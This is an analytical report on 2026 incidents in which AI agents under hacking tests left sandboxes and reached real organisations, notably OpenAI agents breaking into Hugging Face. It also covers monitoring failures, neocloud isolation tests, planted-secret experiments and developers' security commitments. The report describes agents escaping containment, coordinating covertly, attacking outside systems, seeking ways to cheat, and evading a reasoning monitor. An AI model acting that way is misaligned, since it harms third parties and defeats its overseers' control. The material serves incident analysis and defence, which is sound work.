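### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. They usually switch off the normal safeguards to measure its full ability, and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it away from real targets. With the safeguards off, protecting those targets depends on the isolation and on someone watching the test.

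In July 2026 both failed at OpenAI. AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that its monitoring had picked up signs well beforehand. The sandbox included a service for downloading software, and the service itself had internet access. OpenAI responded to the signs as follows:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages with other agents, and saw instances of internet access that the rules forbade.
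- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the message exchange. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it.
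- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident and decided whether to restart did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Two groups inside OpenAI had already seen the messages, but the company did not get that information to the leaders.

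The restart is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, states that the company had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, which no checklist could have included. But by 5 July OpenAI knew that something running in that environment had taken over a supporting service, and two days later it closed the known routes and started the same kind of test again. An owner who had seen all three warnings would have had good reason to wait.

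OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says that they should have.

Checking the test itself for impossible tasks might also have helped. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

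OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the claim rests partly on a case they had already been improved to catch.

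OpenAI found out indirectly. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, wrote to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems triggered an alert. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised, on 20 July, that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

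About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and that discovery. Disclosure took one day.

### What METR could and could not examine

METR's report of 26 August is the main independent evidence about the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 joined the attack.

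The monitoring failure is more striking because hundreds of agents worked together for days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. A single agent misbehaving for a few minutes among tens of thousands would be easy to miss.

However, OpenAI set the scope. METR focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings in May and June and of how OpenAI's staff responded therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions.

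Axios put the missed warnings in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini's news article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits.

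### One contractor and four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review started on 23 July and by the next day had found the three cases of unauthorised access, all during hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside security company.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Each company apparently assumed that the environment was sealed, and neither had checked thoroughly enough to discover that it wasn't. A program that tried to open one outside web page before each test would probably have exposed the error.

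Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records after the fact. Sampling can easily miss events this rare. A random 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six runs, and a 1 percent sample about a 6 percent chance. Anthropic has not published its sample size. Even if the sample had included one of these runs, the review would still have had to detect the problem.

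The full review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered it in August, when it was collecting records for METR and found some that the first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In its later assessment, Anthropic confirmed that the same partner had built all four tests.

Other developers had used Irregular too. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a collection of reports of such cases by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI as saying that a misconfigured Irregular test had let an OpenAI model reach and exploit a real website. A Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular after a Meta model broke into another company's systems. In May, Google's Gemini gained access to three companies during a test that Irregular was running.

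One contractor's setup may explain all four failures, so they should not count as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the fictional target in a test happened to share its name with a real website, so they may have used the same exercise. A shared contractor can spread one mistake across much of the industry, and developers might have found the mistake sooner if they had compared findings.

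Each developer supplied a model with its safeguards off and relied on somebody else's assurance that the environment was closed, without verifying it. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". That is true only if security means protecting Anthropic's own systems. A developer's practices also include how it checks the environments where it sends models without safeguards.

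From April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. The company says it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by third parties.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. According to the report that Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, including some aimed at real people. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI knew the environment was not isolated, so the fault lay in approving the plan without close enough supervision.

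*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, identifies three conditions that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents shared: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A deployment review could have covered all three in advance.

### Who noticed and who published

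| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Time from knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September | Weeks |
| Google | May | July | 18 September | About two months |

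To its credit, Anthropic found its own incidents, but it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice, but IST points out that it was an unusual target because it uses AI in its own defences. If most victims don't notice, the developer's own records may be the only way to find such incidents.

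Google knew about its three cases in July and decided not to publish them. It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. Willison quotes Google's reasoning that the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real.

That argument is fair only as it applies to warning victims. The cases also showed that an isolation check had failed at a contractor that other developers used, regardless of how quickly the model stopped. Publishing in July would have added to the evidence of a shared problem while others were investigating it. Because Google did not publish then, its record also looked cleaner than Anthropic's for seven weeks, although both had models that entered three real organisations.

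The news site The Information reported Meta's case in early August, and a spokesperson then confirmed it. Outsiders also continued to find OpenAI cases. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis, and that other OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found agent activity there too. The edits apparently began on 12 May.

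OpenAI's August reports therefore did not establish the full extent of its agents' activity, even though the company had reviewed millions of records by then. OpenAI may have missed these cases or chosen not to report them. An assessor should treat the first official account of a large incident as a minimum estimate of its extent.

First accounts can also be wrong about causes. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which it said had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that mistake despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims in July. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the open connection remained a necessary part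 of the explanation.

### The repairs

OpenAI's most useful repair may be requiring responders to justify continuing an activity after a severe alert. On 27 June, the staff on call apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI's system had rated it as one of the most severe. The weak point is now that rating, because the rule doesn't apply to a real alert that the system rates too low.

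OpenAI also requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has tightened isolation and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Some repairs were unfinished when OpenAI described them, including a tool to halt tests across the company. It also reported keeping a significant number of workloads paused until they met its new requirements, which suggests that it was enforcing those requirements.

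Anthropic asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment has no internet connection, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to state in the instructions which systems are off limits. It also built a live monitor that blocks attempts to leave an environment. In later trials, this type of monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A second type, which reads records afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

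By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required fixed environments to be certified again before use. The company flagged over 10 percent of the environments, but human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer than they should have.

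It is too early to conclude that the repairs have held. OpenAI's first repair, in July, lasted about two days. The later reports about RubyGems and the wikis concern activity in May, before the August repairs, so they are evidence of weaknesses in OpenAI's detection and disclosure but not of whether the new controls work.

The breach involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, bears on them more directly. On 6 October Willison quoted a report from the Australian parliament in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that since the breach the company had added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. OpenAI had announced similar-sounding controls in August. Kwon may have been describing those controls if the breach came before then, but if it came later, they had left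 a gap.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents in October, and The New York Times reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. As with Medicare, when the activity happened matters more than when it was announced for judging whether a repair worked.

METR has asked developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. Its agreement with Anthropic goes further than its work at OpenAI did. For an initial eight weeks, it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. With that access, METR could ask to see tests that the new gates had blocked from starting, which would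 be better evidence that the review works than another month without a publicly reported incident.

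## Hands-on tests and planted credentials

An assessor can find out whether a safeguard works by waiting for an incident or by asking someone to attack it. Testers with the owner's permission can do things that outside researchers may not, such as exploiting a flaw to see what else it lets them reach. The meaning of their results depends on what they could do and whether the defenders knew about the test in advance.

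### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the tester may do | What the defenders know | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run a program that compares software versions and settings with lists of known flaws | Usually everything, including the date | Which known flaws are present? |
| Penetration test | Exploit flaws in agreed systems, within agreed limits | Usually that a test is under way | Could a skilled attacker get in here, and how far? |
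| Red-team exercise | Pursue a goal, such as copying one file, by most routes a real attacker would try, including deceiving staff | Nothing, apart from a few managers | Would the organisation notice and stop an attack? |
| Canary test | Plant a fake secret and wait for somebody to use it | Usually nothing | Has anyone read data that should be private? |

Suppose an AI developer keeps unreleased results on a rented server. A scan might show that the server runs an outdated program. Penetration testers might use a flaw in that program to read the results, which would prove that the flaw matters. If the security staff knew the test dates, though, the test would be weak evidence of whether they would notice a real thief. A red team might ignore the server and persuade the help desk to reset somebody's password. A fake key stored among the results would reveal a thief who tried to use it, but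 it wouldn't show how the thief got in.

Attacking a system to test it requires its owner's permission, except for light scans of what is already visible from the internet. A canary test doesn't need permission because customers plant fake secrets in their own data and can learn something about a supplier without touching its systems.

AI companies also use the term "red teaming" for attempts to make a model produce harmful answers. A developer can run thousands of those tests without checking whether somebody could steal the model.

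### Rented computing, tested by a customer

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industry, rates "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. For the third edition of its ratings, ClusterMAX 3.0, it tested 32 clusters (groups of linked machines) from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the findings. The testers had a customer's access to machines the providers supplied for testing. They began with version checks and sometimes tried to exploit what looked wrong, so the work combined scanning with penetration testing.

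Most of the serious failures concerned tenant isolation, which keeps customers (tenants) who share equipment from seeing or controlling each other's work. On one provider's internal network, a standard diagnostic program listed 532 machine names and connection points, including some that identified other customers, and the testers stopped there. On another cluster, they could see 80 machines, although their own four machines could not reach each other.

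One provider's monitoring dashboard was meant to show customers only their own machines, but it used an access key that could read every customer's records. When the testers tried the key, they found data about banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

Several providers relied on containers, which package programs separately but let them share one operating system. The testers escaped from containers at more than one provider using a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed and publicised in 2025. They gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) around the container but did not try to break out of it, so the test did not show that this second layer would have stopped them. Nanos and colleagues nevertheless present the case as a good example of layered security.

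In the worst case, a provider ran shared control software against its maker's advice. Other programs on the cluster were more than two years out of date, and the provider had left a management service reachable from the internet. The testers identified three possible ways to run commands on another customer's machines. They built a working attack for one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two accounts of their own. One of the other customers on that equipment was a company selling access to AI models through the routing service OpenRouter.

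Many AI servers contain a network card that is itself a small computer and enforces the separation between customers. On at least one machine, the testers found an open link from the rented server to its card. If a customer tampered with the card, the changes could remain when the next customer rented the server, because wiping the server does not wipe the card.

Researchers had found isolation failures of this kind before. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of its own customer area and reached other customers' data. Wiz's Ami Luttwak warned at the time that containers were not a strong enough barrier between customers.

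SemiAnalysis told every provider about its findings and gave each 90 days to make repairs, and no deadline expired. But Nanos and colleagues counted a repair as complete if they had checked it themselves or if the provider had confirmed it in writing, which is weaker evidence. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their current and prospective customers and investors. SemiAnalysis says this always worked out well, but it also meant that more people knew about a weakness before the provider had fixed it.

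The public part of the article gives no failure rate to support the "most" in its title. It describes individual cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had each problem. The sample could also overstate or understate the problems. One provider blamed a missing security key on its rush to hand over machines that were not yet ready for ordinary customers, while others may have prepared carefully because they knew a reviewer was coming. Results also varied within Microsoft's Azure, which passed some version checks in one environment but had an Nvidia driver that was too old in another.

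The tests are therefore good evidence that these failures occur at companies with important customers, but weak evidence of how common they are. Only a handful of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and the rest mostly updated their software monthly or less often. That would explain how a flaw from 2025 could still work in 2026.

### How a supplier's lapse becomes the developer's

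OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent processors from neoclouds. If a developer puts model weights on a rented machine and another customer can take control of it, that customer can copy the weights without breaking into any system the developer owns. They could also change the model's answers. Some coding tools automatically run the commands a model sends them, so the attacker could run commands on the tool user's computer.

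According to Nanos and colleagues, leading developers rent whole physical machines and generally give the cloud company no more than read-only access to their systems. Container escapes are therefore a bigger problem for start-ups that rent a share of a machine. Renting whole machines protects less against weaknesses in the shared network or a network card that the previous customer tampered with.

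A developer also depends on how quickly its supplier investigates. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that Mixpanel told OpenAI about its breach on 9 November 2025. OpenAI could not have told its customers exactly what they had lost until it got the data 16 days later.

The developer chooses the supplier, decides what to send it and negotiates the contract, which can include a right to test and a deadline for reporting breaches. An assessor can fairly treat those choices as part of the developer's security practice, even when someone else made the technical mistake.

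### Nearly two million planted secrets

HD Moore, creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit and chief research officer at Dragos, led the firm's experiment with fake cloud keys. Between July and November 2026, his team sent AI services nearly two million requests containing planted secrets. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the bait consisted of keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code. Moore controlled the systems the bait led to, so he could see anyone who tried to use it.

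He put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises Ars Technica's report. If someone later used a secret, he could trace it to that request, and so to a time, a model and a provider. The secrets had no legitimate use, and nobody could realistically guess them.

Knowing the provider is not always enough to identify the source of a leak, because several companies may handle one request. A router can pass it to a reseller, the reseller to a host that runs the model, and the host to the model's developer. To narrow down the source, Moore sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to leaks. If only the requests sent through one reseller leaked, that reseller was a more likely source than the host both resellers used.

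His team also used error messages and image downloads to map the companies along each route. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers could not identify. In those cases, even a traceable secret might not reveal which company leaked it.

Moore found signs of compromise at three or more hosts. Under30CEO reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and strangers were still using planted secrets in November. Attackers used the stolen Amazon keys to look for stored files and passwords, and tried to create users of their own so they could return. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so Moore concluded that the thief had copied them where they entered the provider's systems.

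Cybernews reports that some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging functions. Moore concluded that some of them had passed data to people who then used the planted secrets.

The experiment also tested privacy settings. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", meaning that nobody should store them.

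### Other explanations for the alarms

A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a planted key, because a safety filter might open the link to check it, or a chat program might fetch a preview. A visit within seconds is compatible with a promise not to store the request. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that somebody in China first opened 24 days after the request, and that several devices opened later, so somebody must have stored it.

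Even the use of a key can be innocent. Companies such as Truffle Security test leaked keys to see whether they still work, so a single query about which account a key belongs to could come from someone hunting for leaks. Such testing cannot explain an attempt to create new users. Someone may also have stolen Dragos's own list of secrets, but a thief with the whole list would probably have used keys from many more providers.

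A real leak also does not necessarily mean that an attacker broke into the servers running the model. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example. The hosting company Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private store. An AI coding agent then put a key to that store in the company's public code. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five planted credentials, and tested secrets found in them. The leak was still Together AI's fault, but closer monitoring of its live servers would not have prevented it.

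ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* gives two other companies' explanations. Novita said a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The largest theft in Moore's experiment, of about 200 keys, took place in the second half of October, which fits the dates Phala gave, but Dragos did not name the host.

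Phala's case raises doubts about a stronger kind of privacy promise, because the company specialises in protected hardware that should let only approved code read a prompt (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who broke in on 8 November could have watched requests as a server processed them, including those in its confidential mode. These two cases show why customers might test such promises with fake secrets, though they don't show that the technology fails generally.

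Reports differ on which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller writes that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. An assessor should not count the removal against any of these companies without better evidence. OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and adopted Moore's method for its own checks.

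### Silence after a canary test

A provider that set off no alarms may still have leaked data. Two million requests over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route, or about seven a day, so a thief who copied one day's traffic on an average route would get about seven planted secrets. If the thief tried only one in every hundred stolen secrets, the chance of setting off at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 percent. With 200 planted secrets in the stolen traffic, it would be 87 percent. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a canary test needs so many secrets and could miss a short theft. The test could also miss a spy who reads prompts for their content and never uses the secrets.

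The number of affected hosts is therefore a minimum, and it is hard to convert into a failure rate because so many routes include unidentified companies. The experiment mostly covers firms that host or resell other companies' models. It provides little evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic handles prompts that customers send directly, though Moore recommends that companies unable to run models themselves deal directly with a major provider.

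Developers could use the same method internally. A fake key in a training notebook, or a decoy file among the model weights, costs very little and keeps working between formal tests. A fake key beside the one stolen from METR might have raised an alarm on the first day instead of after three weeks, if the thief had tried both.

### Covert tests of banks

Financial supervisors have combined several of these methods for more than a decade. The Bank of England introduced its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

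To start a test, the bank and its supervisor agree which functions matter most, such as making payments, and which systems support them. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. This group manages the risks and can stop the attack.

In the intelligence phase, specialists study the bank as an attacker would. They look for exposed systems and leaked passwords, and work out which criminal groups or states have reason to attack and how they usually operate. They use these findings to write scenarios, which keep the testers from just using the methods they like best. In one such scenario, a criminal group might deceive an employee and then try to send fraudulent payments.

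The testers then run the scenarios against the bank's live systems while its defenders do their normal work. Under TIBER-EU the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, so the testers can move slowly enough to avoid notice. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login, so that the test can examine the inner defences even when the outer ones hold. Readers of the result need to know about any leg-up, because testers who reached the payment system with a login they were given have not shown that an outsider could reach it without one.

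Afterwards the testers and defenders compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. The bank writes a repair plan, and the supervisor can check whether it makes the repairs. The supervisor also helps set the scope, follows the test and sees the results, but it does not carry out the attack. Neither programme gives a pass or fail. When an authority confirms that a TIBER-EU test met the requirements, it confirms that the bank did the test properly, not that the bank is secure.

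Individual results stay confidential, but the Bank of England publishes anonymized summaries of CBEST findings. The weaknesses are mostly familiar: poorly protected passwords, missing updates, insecure settings, employees whom testers could deceive, and monitoring that missed the attack. Banks are wealthy, closely supervised and used to being targets, so they are a useful comparison for AI developers. If skilled testers regularly find such basic faults at large banks, an AI developer whose covert test found nothing should probably ask whether the testers had enough time and freedom.

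The summaries do not show how much the tests improve security. Similar faults appear from year to year, which might mean that banks repair them badly, or only that different banks are tested each year. A fair evaluation would have to retest the same banks to see whether the old attack routes still worked.

### What would have to change for AI developers

The largest gap is in authority. A financial supervisor can require a bank to undergo a test and press it to finish the repairs, but no supervisor runs an established programme of this kind for AI developers. A developer could hire the same kind of testers voluntarily, but it would then decide what they tested and whether outsiders learned of late repairs.

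The targets would also differ, since testers would not be going after payments but might try to copy model weights, steal a training method or alter a model before release. They should not take real weights, because the copy would be a new risk. They could instead try to take a decoy file of the same size, which would also test whether anyone notices terabytes of data leaving.

State attackers are harder to imitate because testers cannot bribe or threaten employees, and few have the means of an intelligence agency. The control group could partly make up for this with a leg-up, such as giving the testers one researcher's access, as if a state had recruited that person, to see what they could copy before anyone intervened. Another scenario could begin with an AI agent inside the network trying to get out, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

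The tests would also have to cover suppliers. EU rules let financial firms that share an IT supplier test it jointly, and developers that rent from the same neocloud could do this too. A joint check of Irregular's test environments might have found the open internet connections before four developers' models used them.

Test results would be hard to anonymize because there are so few leading developers. A summary saying that testers got into "one firm" through a particular product could identify the company to anyone who knows the industry. It would be safer to publish details that don't show an attacker where to start, such as how long the test lasted, what help the testers received, whether the defenders noticed, and how many serious findings were still open after three months.

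### What developers publish about tests and bounties

Developers have mostly announced tests without publishing results. In March 2025 OpenAI said it was working with the security firm SpecterOps on simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. The plan was sensible and broad, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether any attacks had succeeded or how quickly its staff had noticed them.

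Bug bounties let many more people test a company's systems, within published rules. OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 at the same time as the SpecterOps announcement. A high reward attracts better researchers, but the rules matter at least as much. They normally cover only systems that the company owns, because it cannot authorise attacks on anyone else's. Even an excellent bounty programme could therefore miss an easier route through suppliers' software, which is how Cathedral got into Anthropic.

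The company running a bug bounty also decides which flaws qualify and which become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies rewarded researchers for flaws in AI agents without publicising the flaws. The payments suggest that the companies took the reports seriously, but their silence makes it harder for users to know whether they were at risk and leaves assessors without the repair times that would make a bounty useful evidence. According to Nanos and colleagues, the chip maker AMD refused a researcher $10,000 by retroactively excluding his type of attack.

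Bug bounties are much rarer among neoclouds, the companies that rent out processors. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one, Together AI, that paid for vulnerability reports, and most of the others offered only a contact address. Together AI's coding agent published the key that gave access to prompts from the company's customers.

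## What developers publish and what their staff report

Developers rarely publish the results of attacks on their own systems, so outsiders often have to judge their security from public commitments and staff accounts. The commitments are mostly in safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for managing severe risks from their models. These commitments are easy to compare, but they may not match what a company does. Current and former staff sometimes describe what happens in practice, though outsiders can seldom check their accounts.

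### Promises that someone could check

A promise is checkable if two people with access to the company's records would probably agree on whether the company kept it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in 2024 it finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. The delay was clear because the promise contained a number, which a promise of "appropriate" security does not. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months.

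METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 developers with published frameworks covered the security of model weights. The exception was Naver, a South Korean company. But a framework can cover the subject in a single vague sentence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes and scores the commitments of the same 12 companies. It gave xAI zero for its security measures, although METR counted xAI among the 11.

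The table pairs promises that are easier to check with ones that are harder to check. Anthropic's promises come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The other developers' promises come from the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, and some have changed since. Meta, for example, now refers to an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework", but the framework they scored had a different name.

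| Developer | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Once its models can automate AI research, at least one disinterested outside expert will review its risk reports | It will maintain or improve "a number of noteworthy security controls" |
| OpenAI | Independent security audits for models it rates as having "High" capability | No statement of how much security would be enough |
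| Google DeepMind | A RAND security level for each dangerous capability | Stronger security is "recommended" |
| Meta | Access to the most dangerous models "strictly limited to a small number of experts" | Little detail on how it would enforce the limit |
| xAI | No specific security measure | It has "implemented appropriate information security standards" |

Meta does not define "a small number", but an auditor could at least count the people with access. Nobody could check xAI's promise with a similar count. Two xAI keys kept working after outsiders warned about them in 2025, but xAI could argue that its standards were appropriate, so it is hard to say whether it broke the promise.

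A security promise may be easy to check but matter little. For example, Amazon names the exact encryption standards it uses, which an auditor could quickly confirm, but encryption does little against a thief who has stolen a credential that can decrypt the files.

Some of the most precise descriptions of security controls are non-binding. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the controls it planned for more dangerous models. Staff who wanted access to model weights would need a hardware login device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders, have its security team review infrastructure changes, and regularly audit its cloud settings. It called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. An assessor could use the list to ask, for example, whether the cloud audits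 covered the website system that exposed drafts about Claude Mythos in March 2026.

### How Anthropic's security promises changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger security for more capable models. Once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic had not yet defined the security it would require at the next level.

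On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. These are partly meant to prevent theft of the weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

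The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet. That is more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break, but the change matters to anyone worried about spies, because a government that recruits a researcher avoids many of the defences that stop outsiders.

In version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic began to separate what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone.

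Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its influence. This is a stronger argument about pausing development than about security, because a developer can improve its defences without stopping work, though the strictest measures would slow its researchers and cost a lot. A thief can also steal one company's weights however careful the others are.

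The new policy covers insiders again, but mostly through goals and recommendations. Anthropic recommends that developers eventually restrict even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Its own plan includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

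These security goals are part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved the goal of launching the moonshot projects, which shows that work had started but does not show that the company had become harder to steal from. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

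The new policy requires Anthropic to publish reports on the overall risk from its models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, has been able to request outside reviews of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic kept its existing security promise but dropped the rule that more dangerous models would automatically require stronger security.

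### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

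Each criterion has a checklist, and each company received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A company that did not mention the subject got 0, and one that partly addressed it, with little detail, got 25. Statements worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

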